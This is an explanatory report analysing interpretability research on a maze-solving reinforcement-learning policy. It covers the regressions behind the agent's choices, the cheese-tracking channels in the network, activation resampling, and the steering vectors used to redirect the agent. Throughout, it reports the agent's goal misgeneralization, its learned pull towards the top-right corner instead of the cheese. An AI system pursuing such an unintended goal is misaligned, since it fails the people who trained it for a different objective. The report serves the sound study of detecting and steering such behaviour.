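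On that assumption, when all three distances are average, z is 1.355 and the model predicts that the mouse has about an 80% chance of getting the cheese. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, z falls to −0.05 and the chance to 49%. If it is one standard deviation closer, the chance rises to 94%. The overall rate is only 71%, lower than the 80% for an average maze, because a difficult maze lowers the mouse's chances by more than an easy one can raise them.

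The other two distances have smaller effects. Increasing the number of steps from the decision square by one standard deviation lowers the chance from 80% to 69%, and increasing the straight-line distance by one standard deviation lowers it to 70%. The two distances usually increase together, and if both increase by one standard deviation, the chance falls to 57%.

The three-distance model is still wrong in 17.6% of mazes. Always predicting cheese is wrong in 28.6%, so the model makes about 38% fewer errors.

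Some of the remaining errors come from chance. Even someone who knew that the mouse had a 49% chance of reaching the cheese in a given maze would predict the outcome wrong about half the time. The other errors presumably come from features of the mazes that the three distances don't capture. With only one run per maze, we can't tell how large each share is.

### Two distances that rise together

Dan Braun, who read the team's first write-up, warned that the coefficients of correlated variables are hard to interpret and that even their signs can be misleading. This problem, called multicollinearity, affects the two distances from the decision square to the cheese. Cheese that is many steps away is usually far away in a straight line too, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.886.

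A regression can still estimate the combined effect of two such variables, but it is hard to separate their individual effects. Most mazes don't help, because both distances are short or both are long. In the useful mazes, a long, winding corridor leads to cheese that is close to the decision square.

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much this overlap increases the uncertainty of a coefficient:

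VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one variable's variation that the other variables can predict. With two variables, it is the square of their correlation. Squaring 0.886 gives 0.785, which implies a VIF of about 4.65. Grietzer reports 4.64 for the step distance and 4.66 for the straight-line distance, so nearly all of the inflation comes from the correlation between these two variables. Both values exceed 4, the level the team treats as a warning sign. The margin of error on each coefficient grows with the square root of the VIF, so it is about 2.2 times as wide as it would be without this correlation.

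The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has a variance inflation factor of only 1.05, so Braun's objection does little to weaken its coefficient, which is the largest in the three-distance model.

The problem is much worse when one model includes all six individually predictive variables. The straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the 5×5 region then have VIFs of about 108, which means that the other variables predict more than 99% of the variation in each. The separate coefficients of these two distances therefore mean very little.

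### Watching for changes of sign

Grietzer consulted a statistician, who knew of no quick and rigorous solution but suggested adding and dropping variables while watching the accuracy and the signs of the coefficients. If a distance has a negative coefficient on its own but a positive one alongside other variables, its coefficient may reflect its correlation with those variables rather than any effect on the mouse.

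The next table shows the coefficients in four of Grietzer's models. A dash means that the variable was not in the model.

| Variable | Six variables | Three | Four | Five |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −2.522 | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.200 | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.523 | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
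| Cheese to corner, steps | 1.142 | – | 1.099 | 0.038 |
| Cheese to 5×5 region, straight line | 0.282 | – | – | – |
| Cheese to 5×5 region, steps | −0.003 | – | – | – |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, straight line | – | – | – | 1.239 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

In the six-variable model, only the first three distances keep a clearly negative coefficient. Of the other three coefficients, two become positive and one falls almost to zero. Grietzer therefore chose the first three distances for the smaller model.

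For one variable in the six-variable model, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, Mini and colleagues give a coefficient of +0.523, while Grietzer gives −0.523. They probably dropped a minus sign, since they say that this variable kept its sign, and its coefficient in their three-variable model is negative.

The coefficient for steps to the cheese stays negative but roughly doubles in size, from −0.577 to −1.211, when one more variable is added to the model. Mini and colleagues therefore caution against relying on the sizes of the coefficients.

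Grietzer averaged the six-variable model over 2,000 random splits, and Mini and colleagues report that the three chosen variables were the only ones whose coefficients never changed sign. This is weaker evidence than 2,000 independent samples would provide, because every split draws on the same 5,239 runs and any two training sets share about 80% of their mazes. If an unusual feature of the sample pushed a coefficient in the wrong direction, it would do so in nearly every split.

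The team also fitted models to 200 random subsets of the variables. The coefficients for the two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign. Grietzer reports "a few sign flips" for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, but Mini and colleagues report none.

Even if Grietzer's account is right, a few sign flips shouldn't worry us much, because some subsets would have included both this distance and the almost identical distance to the 5×5 region. A model can give one a large negative coefficient and the other a positive one with hardly any effect on its predictions.

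### The factor with the unexpected sign

The team's first analysis had a fourth factor, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5×5 region. With all four factors, the model predicted the mouse's choice correctly 83.3% of the time, against a baseline of 69.1% in that sample. The fourth coefficient was +1.326, so the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner region.

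The team had expected the opposite, that decision squares near the corner would favour the cheese, because in training the mouse nearly always had to choose near the corner. The distance from the decision square to the corner had the expected negative coefficient when it was the only variable, but removing it from the four-factor model made the predictions clearly worse. The team admitted they were confused.

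Grietzer later discarded the factor as a statistical artifact. Adding almost any fourth variable to the three chosen distances improved accuracy, but the new variable often had the opposite sign from when it was used alone. The improvements also didn't accumulate when Grietzer added several such variables at once. Grietzer concluded that these effects matched no intuitive mechanism.

The mechanism may be simple, though, because the route between the cheese and the corner always passes through the decision square. In the 9×9 example maze, that route had 22 steps, with 8 on the cheese's side of the square and 14 on the corner's.

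The four-variable model includes the steps from the decision square to the cheese. If that number stays at 8 and the total rises from 22 to 30, the extra 8 steps are all on the way to the corner. The positive coefficient of 1.099 therefore means the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther away. We would expect this from an agent that is drawn to both places but less strongly to distant ones.

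The five-variable model supports this reading. It adds the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, another measure of how far away the corner is. Adding it lowers the coefficient for steps between the cheese and the corner from 1.099 to 0.038 but raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The two variables seem to carry much of the same information, which would also explain why their combined benefit is smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

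This reading could also explain why the decision square's distance from the corner predicts nothing on its own. When the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese probably tends to be far from the corner too. A greater distance from the corner to the decision square makes the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, but a greater distance from the corner to the cheese makes it less likely, so the two effects could roughly cancel.

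None of this proves that the distance to the corner affects the choice. The team could test whether it does by editing mazes to lengthen only the route to the corner, but they report no such edits.

### Dropping one distance at a time

To see how much each of the three chosen distances contributes, Grietzer removed them from the model:

| Distances left in the model | Accuracy |
| --- | ---: |
| All three | 82.4% |
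| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |
| Only cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% |

Removing the distance between the cheese and the corner as a predictor lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Removing either measure of the distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy by less than one point, but removing both lowers it by 5.1. Knowing how far the cheese is from the decision square therefore clearly helps, but either measure can largely replace the other.

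By this test, the straight-line distance contributes slightly more than the distance in steps, but the difference is too small to rank them. The losses of 0.7 and 0.5 points correspond to about 37 and 26 mazes in the whole sample.

### Lengthening only the corridor

Editing a maze can separate distances that are usually correlated. In large mazes, the team lengthened the corridor between the decision square and the cheese while keeping both ends in place. This increased the number of steps without changing any of the straight-line distances.

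Grietzer reports that the longer corridor reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. The team measured the first move at the decision square, which avoids the problem of stray moves on long paths. Mini and colleagues show a pair of these mazes, and the policy is far less likely to pursue the cheese in the one with the longer corridor.

This is better evidence about the number of steps than anything in the regressions, because the team changed the distance themselves. But they don't say how many mazes they edited or give an average effect. Rebuilding a corridor also changes the pattern of walls in the picture, and the network might respond to the new pattern instead of the length. A consistent result across many different edits would make that explanation less likely.

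The straight-line distance to the cheese is harder to isolate. To change it without changing the other two distances, the researchers have to move the cheese while keeping it the same distance from the corner, and rebuild the corridor with the same number of steps. Grietzer describes the team's experience with such edits as mixed and limited, with results that were often suggestive but hard to interpret.

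### A second sample

Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs. The variables ranked in the same order, and the same coefficients changed sign. But this time, the three-distance model was just as accurate without the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

This variable improved accuracy by 0.7 points in one sample but not at all in the next, so it may have no effect on the mouse. Grietzer was surprised by the second result and calls it the biggest source of doubt about the variable. That result is stronger evidence than the thousands of random splits because it comes from new runs.

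It may also have an effect too small to show up in the accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses 50%. Grietzer suspects the effect would be clearer in the network's scores for each move near the decision square.

Mini and colleagues report that their conclusions held on another 10,000 mazes. They don't mention that visual distance to the cheese was the one distance that didn't help predict the agent's choice in this second sample. Yet they conclude that being visually close to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. Turner said after Grietzer's analysis that the first write-up shouldn't have made this effect a headline result.

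Of the three distances, the straight-line distance to the cheese has the weakest support. The number of steps to the cheese has much better support, mainly from the edited mazes. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has the strongest support, because it improves the predictions by far the most and barely overlaps with the other two. Grietzer is very confident that both the number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner affect the agent's choice.

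### The cheese's distance from the corner

Individual mazes also suggest that cheese near the corner attracts the mouse more strongly. In the pair of mazes with cheese slightly off the route to the corner, the mouse made a detour for the cheese in one maze but ignored it in the other, even though the ignored cheese was closer both in steps and in a straight line (2 squares rather than about 2.8). The main difference that could explain this is that the ignored cheese was much farther from the corner.

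MacDiarmid's heatmaps of success by cheese position show the same pattern. MacDiarmid noted that the relationship isn't linear and that the plots aren't direct evidence of causation.

The agent always reached the cheese when the cheese was inside the training region, which could account for part of the regression result. The two descriptions of the sample don't make clear whether it included such mazes. If it did, some of the apparent effect of distance would only reflect whether the cheese was inside or outside the region.

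Grietzer also believes that the effects of distance are fairly smooth, with no thresholds. Logistic regression can't establish this, because it fits a smooth curve to any data. A threshold would be easier to see in the heatmaps, but grouping positions into 5×5 blocks could hide a sharp drop over two or three squares.

The cheese's position can matter this much even though the network's convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, because the layers after them have separate weights for each position. Those later layers can respond more strongly to cheese in some parts of the picture than in others. The team is confident that the relationship is real but less sure that the network uses this exact distance.

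A more serious problem is that the eleven variables did not include maze size. Cheese very far from the corner is always in a large maze, so the regressions have the same weakness as the heatmaps. If large mazes are harder for some other reason, such as having more forks where the mouse can go wrong, that difficulty could appear in the regressions as an effect of the cheese's distance from the corner.

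The maze edits partly address this concern. Grietzer reports that the team also changed the cheese's distance from the corner by hand, with few side effects, and that this changed the agent's behaviour as expected. The team gives no figures for these edits, so we can't use them to work out how much of the coefficient of −1.405 comes from maze size.

Fitting the three-distance model separately to each of the larger maze sizes would show whether the cheese's distance from the corner still predicts the mouse's choice when every maze is the same size. Grietzer's existing sample could be large enough for this. It averages more than 400 mazes for each of the twelve sizes, although the smallest sizes probably have fewer because decision squares should be rarer there.

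## How the network carries the position of the cheese

The regressions relate the layout of a maze to where the mouse goes, but they don't show how the network gets from one to the other. To find out how the 5×5 agent uses the position of the cheese, the team recorded activations inside the network and then changed some of them.

The researchers worked at a layer about halfway through the network. By that point the picture has passed through eight of the fifteen convolutional layers, and two pooling steps have shrunk it from 64×64 to 16×16. The layer outputs 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The grids keep the layout of the maze, so an activation near the top right mostly reflects what is near the top right of the picture. Each activation covers an area about one and a half maze squares wide and one and a half high.

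Turner says the team tried one kind of edit at every available layer and chose this layer because the results looked interesting. Other layers may be harder to control.

### Eleven channels out of 128

Peli Grietzer looked through the channels one at a time and noticed that channel 55 had positive values (normally around 0.6) where the cheese was and negative values (normally around −0.2) elsewhere. If the cheese moves to the left, so does the positive patch. When Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, the mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and nothing else visibly changed.

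Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose activations track the cheese's position: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network represents this position redundantly, though the channels don't all have the same effect. Raising an activation in channel 88 affects the mouse in much the same way as raising one in channel 55, but channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze.

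A search by eye can also miss information that the network carries. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined earlier layers of one of Langosco's maze networks and found no single channel that activated at the cheese's location. They suggested that the network might have learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in a similar place during training. That can't be right for the 5×5 agent, because the eleven channels carry the cheese's position, and later layers can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded.

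Trim and Grayston's second method suggests a better explanation. They grouped the positions in the first layer by their values across all the channels at once, and some groups picked out the cheese. So the first layer carries the cheese's position in a combination of channels. Some of the other 117 channels at the halfway layer could carry it in the same way, and nobody would notice by looking at them one by one. When Trim and Grayston tried this method on the layer that contains channel 55, the results were too muddled to interpret.

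### Swapping in activations from another maze

A channel that follows the cheese doesn't necessarily influence the mouse. It might also carry other information, such as where the walls are. The team's hypothesis was that the eleven channels affect the mouse only by passing on the cheese's position in the picture. They tested this by resampling, which means replacing activations with those from a different maze:

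1. Run the network on maze A and record its action probabilities.
2. Generate maze B, which has different walls. Put its cheese either at the same position in the picture as in maze A or somewhere else. Run the network on maze B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on maze A again, but pause at the halfway layer and overwrite the eleven channels with the saved values. Leave the other 117 channels alone.
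4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.

If the hypothesis is right, swapping in activations from a maze with cheese at the same position should not change the mouse's behavior, even though all the walls are different. Swapping in activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved.

Mini and colleagues did this for 200 mazes and checked whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was at a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was at the same position. The cheese's position therefore accounts for much of these channels' effect, but the 11% shows that they also carry other information.

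The 40% doesn't measure how much of the agent's cheese-seeking depends on the eleven channels. Even a perfect swap would often leave the top move unchanged, for example because the mouse was already heading for the corner or because the new position lies down the same corridor. The other 117 channels also still come from maze A, so any that carry the cheese's position will carry the old one.

The team also measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over every open square, in 30 mazes. For comparison, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest:

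| Channels replaced | Cheese at the same position | Cheese at a random position |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

When the cheese's position differs, the change in the policy is about 43% larger for the cheese-tracking channels and slightly smaller for the random channels. This fits the hypothesis, but the cheese-tracking channels still change the policy by 0.88% when the position is the same, which is more than the random channels do. If they carried only the cheese's position, that change should be near zero.

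Mini and colleagues suggest that they may by chance have selected channels that strongly influence the mouse's moves. A comparison of two single channels supports this. Replacing channel 52, which the team picked at random, changes the probabilities by 0.06% wherever the cheese is, while replacing channel 55 changes them by 0.18% with the cheese at the same position and 0.31% with it at a random one. Such a selection would explain why the cheese-tracking channels have a bigger effect than the others, but not why replacing channels has any effect when the cheese hasn't moved. The hypothesis is probably a good but incomplete approximation.

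These percentages are small because they are averages over whole mazes, and most squares are in corridors with only one sensible way to go. A 13×13 maze has 97 open squares, so if the policy completely reversed its choice at one fork and changed nowhere else, the average change would be at most about 1%, even though the mouse might end up on the other side of the maze. The decision-square figures are therefore more informative.

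When the swapped-in activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that position, but when they came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, it usually went to the top-right corner instead. The mouse responds to real cheese in much the same way. Channel 55 tracks the cheese in both places, so cheese far from the corner probably affects the mouse less because later layers give less weight to that part of the image, not because these channels fail to track it.

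Swaps like these don't work in every kind of agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, using activations from runs in which either the goal or the agent had moved. Replacing activations at a single layer did not change the model's next action in any of 456 attempts.

### Steering the mouse with one number

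If later layers get the cheese's position from channel 55, writing a false position into that channel should send the mouse there. The team calls this retargeting. On every move, they run the network as usual up to the halfway layer, set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the network finish. The mouse often ignores the real cheese and goes to the part of the maze that matches the edited activation.

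Changing one activation out of 32,768 is surprisingly enough to do this, but the change is large. The usual value at the cheese is about 0.6, so +5.5 is roughly nine times as high. The team tuned the +5.5 by hand on a single maze, seed 0.

The mouse still finds its way through the maze after the edit, which suggests that the network doesn't use the cheese to locate the top right. If it did, a false cheese signal in one channel and a true one in the others should have disrupted its navigation.

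The negative values in channel 55 seem to matter little. The team replaced the whole channel with artificial values, −0.2 everywhere except +5.6 at the target, and the mouse went to the target about as readily as before. The main side effect was a slightly weaker attraction to the real cheese, presumably because the replacement removed the positive patch at the cheese.

In seed 0, retargeting works reliably in the top half of the maze and less reliably in the bottom half, and in some mazes it fails altogether. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed that editing about eleven activations would get the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but hadn't checked.

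Mini and colleagues later measured the effect in the first 100 mazes. They took the cheese out, aimed the mouse at each open square in turn, and calculated the normalized path probability, their name for the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the path from the start to the target. They tried three versions of the edit:

- +5.5 in channel 55 alone
- +2.3 in the seven channels that seemed most effective
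- +1.0 in all eleven cheese-tracking channels

In 13×13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. Spreading the edit over more channels therefore helps a little, even though it changes each activation much less.

These figures are not success rates. If every correct move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. The actual averages combine squares the mouse reaches easily with squares it hardly ever reaches. With the seven-channel edit, the score is around 0.9 on the route from the start to the top-right corner and below 0.3 at 25 steps off that route.

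The unmodified policy also scores lower on squares far from the route, so the edit doesn't account for all of that decline. To allow for this, the team divided the score with the edit by the score without it. The ratio is about 5 for targets close to the route and falls with distance. It stays above 1, so on average the edit makes even remote squares easier to reach.

The effect of maze size is less clear. Mini and colleagues find that the average score falls as mazes get larger, while Turner noticed that the agent tends to be less retargetable in small mazes. Both could be true, because a small maze has few forks and short paths, so most squares score fairly well without any edit and the edit can change little.

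The team removed the cheese for these measurements, so the false signal did not have to compete with a real one. The scores might be lower in a maze with cheese.

### Cheese circuits that nobody has found

The team then put real cheese on each target square without editing the network. This drew the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of finding the cheese, outside the eleven channels, because otherwise writing a position into those channels should probably have worked as well as moving the cheese.

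That inference assumes that the edits imitate cheese well, but they are crude. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect up to 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, while the edit changes one. The edit also uses the same value in all eleven channels, although later layers don't use all of those channels in the same way. The edits could therefore have a weaker effect than real cheese even if no other channels were involved.

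A fairer test would be to copy all the activations of the eleven channels from a version of the same maze with cheese on the target square, and see whether the mouse goes there as readily as it goes to real cheese. The researchers came close to this in their resampling experiments, but they used different mazes and didn't calculate path probabilities.

The conclusion is probably right anyway. The researchers picked out the eleven channels by eye, so they would have missed any position that the network encodes in a combination of channels.

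*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study summarising a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, gives a reason to expect such combinations. It examines a smaller network that plays Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects up to three coloured keys and then a gem. Some channels halfway through the maze network visibly respond to the cheese, and the Heist network's first layer similarly had channels that picked out a particular key or the gem. In later layers, however, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, with different levels of activation for different objects.

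In the Heist study, most of the single-position edits that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. According to the study, edits like these exploit structure in the network's weights and may not show how the network normally behaves. The same concern applies to the +5.5 edit to channel 55. Resampling is better evidence of what the channels ordinarily do, since all the values it inserts come from real mazes.

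### The cheese vector

The first edit that the team tried was a different one, and it came before anyone had noticed channel 55. They ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without it, with the mouse at the start both times. The cheese vector is the difference between the two sets of activations at the halfway layer:

cheese vector = Activ(maze, cheese, start) − Activ(maze, no cheese, start)

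It contains 32,768 numbers, one for each activation. The researchers then add a multiple of it to the activations on every later move, wherever the mouse is:

new activations = original activations + α × cheese vector

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and setting it to +1 adds it.

The team illustrates this with an imaginary layer of two activations. Suppose they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so that the cheese vector is (1, 1). While the mouse is still at the start, subtracting the vector turns (1, 3) back into (0, 2). The remaining layers then receive exactly what they would if there were no cheese, so the result is guaranteed.

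The guarantee no longer holds once the mouse moves. Suppose it is now in the top-right corner, where the activations with the cheese in view are (0, 0). Subtracting the same vector gives (−1, −1), but the network would not necessarily have produced (−1, −1) in that corner without the cheese. The researchers never recompute the vector for the new position, so only a test can show whether it still works there.

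In the first 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector cuts the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability goes to the move towards the top-right corner, and the other moves hardly change. The probability of moving towards the cheese rises noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

To test whether any disturbance of this size would make the mouse ignore the cheese, the team added random numbers of similar magnitude to the same activations, and the mouse stopped moving coherently. When they subtracted the cheese vector instead, it still travelled competently, usually towards the top right.

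The layers up to this point work locally, which helps explain this result. Cheese in the middle of the picture affects only a patch of about 10×10 activations in each channel, and the mouse affects a similar patch around its own position. In the largest mazes, the two can be so far apart (roughly 16 squares, horizontally or vertically) that their patches don't overlap, so the mouse's position doesn't affect the cheese's patch. If the patches don't overlap at either the mouse's starting position or its current one, subtracting the vector removes the cheese's contribution exactly. When the mouse is closer, the patches overlap and the subtraction is only approximate.

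One reader of the team's first write-up pointed out that subtracting the vector at the first layer, from the pixels themselves, would erase the cheese from the picture. The reader expected similar results at any layer where the network is still mostly decoding the image, and expected the subtraction to fail once the network had begun to plan its moves. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* finds that some channels in the last convolutional layer already indicate directions such as up or right.

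### Adding the vector, and moving it to other mazes

The team first thought that the cheese vector represented a general desire for cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse keener to reach the cheese, but in the 5×5 agent it had almost no effect. Trying other values of α made little difference.

Grietzer proposed that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. On this view, subtracting the vector gives the later layers a signal that no cheese is there. Adding it gives them a strong signal that cheese is there, which has no effect because the network already detects the cheese clearly.

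If Grietzer is right, a cheese vector from one maze should work in another maze only when the cheese is in the same part of the picture. The team tested this with seeds 0 and 795, which have different walls but cheese at the same position. The vector from seed 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in seed 795 but had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese is elsewhere. Mini and colleagues report that vectors generally transfer if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. We would expect roughly this tolerance from a grid in which each activation covers one and a half squares.

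A general desire for cheese would not have depended so much on location. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence against the team's first idea than the failure of addition, which might have had some other cause.

Turner also tried the method on the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained with different cheese regions. Before looking, Turner gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work in at least 7 of them. It worked in nearly all of them, so the method doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the 5×5 agent. The 1×1 agent is a trivial case, because it has no cheese-seeking to remove. The 2×2 agent's result is ambiguous, because that agent rarely goes towards the cheese.

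Adding the cheese vector did make one of these networks, the 6×6 agent in seed 0, seek the cheese more. This is consistent with Grietzer's proposal if that agent's cheese signal is normally too weak to have its full effect, but nobody seems to have checked whether it is.

The method has had less success in Heist. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that steering of this kind was far less effective there than adding a single constant to every activation in a layer. With one such constant, the agent went from collecting the blue key first 93% of the time to collecting the green key first 94% of the time. A cheese vector may work well partly because the maze has only one kind of object to find.

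### Does subtracting the vector just hide the cheese?

One test is to compare the unmodified network's policy in a maze without the cheese to its policy in the same maze with the cheese in place and the vector subtracted. If subtracting the vector only hides the cheese, the two policies should be the same on every square.

The two vector fields are practically identical in seeds 0 and 12 but differ in seed 7. Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important part of what the subtraction does, but not all of it. They base this on individual mazes and don't say how often the two conditions match. They could have found out by removing the cheese and measuring the probability of moving towards its old position at the same 100 decision squares. If the median were also about 0.03, the case that the subtraction hides the cheese would be much stronger.

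Seed 7 may be an exception because it is a maze of only 5×5 squares, where the mouse is always so near the cheese that the two affect many of the same activations. A vector computed with the mouse at the start would then poorly match the cheese's contribution when the mouse is elsewhere. One maze can't confirm this, but it would be easy to test whether mismatches are more common in small mazes and on squares close to the cheese, as they should be if this explanation is right.

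The 14×14 agent is harder to explain this way. With the vector subtracted, it weakly avoids the cheese, whereas an agent that merely couldn't see the cheese should ignore it. Turner suspects that the subtraction was too strong for this network and that a smaller multiple would work better. Subtracting too much would leave a negative cheese signal where there should be none, which could make the agent avoid the cheese if later layers respond to negative values there.

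For the 5×5 agent, the idea that subtracting the vector hides the cheese explains most of what the researchers saw. The vector works only near the position it came from, adding it does nothing, and in at least some mazes the mouse behaves as though the cheese were gone. After the subtraction, the mouse still sets off confidently, usually for the top right.

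## How the pull towards the corner shows up inside the network

The mouse still heads for the top right without a cheese signal, so something else in the network must draw it there. The team reports no channels that track the corner the way channel 55 tracks the cheese. Starting from an observation by Peli Grietzer, they did find a way to strengthen the pull.

### A corridor to the corner of the picture

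The smaller mazes are padded on all sides, so their top-right corners lie well inside the picture. Grietzer noticed that the mouse is more likely to go to the top right when the top-right square it can reach is closer to the corner of the picture.

If that holds generally, the pull should be strongest in the largest mazes, whose corners coincide with the corner of the picture. This is one way maze size, which the regressions left out, could affect whether the mouse gets the cheese.

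Turner used the observation to build a second vector. A teammate had objected that if adding and subtracting activations worked so well, the team should have found more than one useful vector. Turner had already looked for others without success and gave the new idea a 30% chance of working on the first attempt, but it did.

The method takes an ordinary maze and opens a corridor from it to the top-right corner of the picture. The mouse is at the start in both versions, and the cheese stays where it is. The top-right vector is the difference between the two sets of activations at the halfway layer:

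top-right vector = Activ(maze with corridor, cheese, start) − Activ(maze, cheese, start)

Mini and colleagues print the formula with the two terms reversed and the cheese missing from the maze with the corridor. Both are probably mistakes, because their appendix gives the order above and Turner writes that the cheese doesn't change. A full-size maze already reaches the corner of the picture, so there should be no corridor to add, and the vector presumably has to come from a smaller maze.

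### Adding works, subtracting doesn't

As with the cheese vector, the researchers add the top-right vector on every later move, wherever the mouse is. In seed 0, where the arrows normally meet at a dead end on the right, this sends the mouse to the top-right corner. In seed 22, another maze with a dead end, the arrows also turn towards the top right.

Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector made the move towards the corner more likely. They call the effect strong but plot it without stating an average. Subtracting the vector did not make that move less likely.

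The strength of the edit matters less than one might expect. In seed 0, adding half the vector has a minor effect and adding all of it has a large one. At five or ten times the vector, the policy is still roughly sensible. At twenty times, it favours moving down or left, away from the corner, on every square. In seed 1 the vector has no effect, but that maze is only 3×3 squares and involves very few decisions.

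Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right, and that the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but it doesn't.

A reader of Turner's write-up proposed that the vector changes what the network detects without changing its preferences, so adding the vector has much the same effect as opening the corridor. The reader gave a deliberately simple example of an agent that values each square at *x* + *y*, its column plus its row, with 10 extra for the cheese. In a 15×15 maze in the middle of the grid, opening the corridor moves the farthest reachable corner from column 20, row 20 to column 25, row 25. This raises the highest reachable *x* + *y* by 10, the same amount as the cheese bonus, even though the agent values every square as before.

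This would explain why subtracting the vector fails in an ordinary maze, which has no corridor to remove. Similarly, adding the cheese vector does nothing when the network already detects the cheese. If so, subtracting the vector should weaken the pull in a maze that does have the corridor. This is guaranteed while the mouse is at the start, because the subtraction gives exactly the activations for the maze without the corridor. A real test would need the mouse on other squares, but neither Turner nor Mini and colleagues report one.

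### Using the vector in other mazes

The vector from seed 0 also makes the mouse go to the corner in seed 2, which has different walls. In seed 28, the mouse goes up and then right but doesn't quite reach the corner. Vectors from small mazes can have stranger effects. When Turner added the vector from seed 1 in the larger maze of seed 60, the mouse travelled competently to the middle.

The reader's proposal can explain that result. Seed 1 is a 3×3 maze in the centre of the picture, so its corridor starts near the centre. If the vector represents an opening in that part of the picture, it could well draw the mouse there.

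Turner was surprised that the vector works in other mazes, since the network might have mixed information about the corner with information about the walls. It may work there partly because the layers up to this point operate locally, so the vector is zero except around the corridor and contains no information about walls elsewhere in the maze. In seed 0, most of the vector's effect on the policy is in the upper-right quarter of the maze.

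Turner found that the network responds to an open square in the corner of the picture only if the mouse can reach it.

The researchers can also add the top-right vector and subtract the cheese vector at the same time. The mouse then ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two edits didn't interfere. If each edit changes only its own part of the grid, they are unlikely to interfere unless the cheese is near the corridor. In the heading of their appendix on the subject, they say only that the vectors "sometimes" don't interfere, and it would be worth checking whether the exceptions are mazes with cheese near the top right.

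### Channels for "up" and "right"

The vectors change what later layers receive, but they don't show how those layers determine the move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, the ARENA project, examined the last convolutional layer of the 5×5 agent. That layer's output goes to the two fully connected layers that produce the scores for each move.

One experiment used two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse has to go up to get the cheese in one and right in the other. Rotating them gave eight mazes. Of the channels that responded differently across these mazes, channel 121 stood out. Its activations added up to 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the path to the cheese led up, and to between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. High values appear only around the mouse, so the channel seems to indicate an upward move rather than a place. Channel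 73 does the same for moves to the right.

The next step was to put the mouse on the decision square of random 25×25 mazes and keep only those in which the channel's total was above 30. The table shows, as percentages of those mazes, what lay in the channel's direction and whether the mouse's most likely move was to go that way:

| Channel and cheese position | Cheese that way, mouse goes | Corner that way, mouse goes | Cheese that way, mouse doesn't go | Corner that way, mouse doesn't go |
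| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 121 (up), training region | 99.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 121 (up), elsewhere | 34.7 | 60.4 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 73 (right), training region | 98 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 73 (right), elsewhere | 33 | 65 | 0 | 2 |

When channel 73 had a high value and the cheese was in the training region, the mouse went right, towards the cheese, in 98% of mazes. When the value was high but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of mazes, but this took it towards the cheese in only 33% and towards the corner in 65%. The results for channel 121 and upward moves were nearly the same.

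The paths to the cheese and the corner split at every decision square, including those in the training region. In that region, a high value in these channels marks the path to the cheese almost every time, so the channels don't simply point to the corner. The same channel mostly follows the cheese in one set of mazes and the corner in the other. The farther the cheese is from the corner, the less often channel 121 marks the path to the cheese, which agrees with the behavioural statistics.

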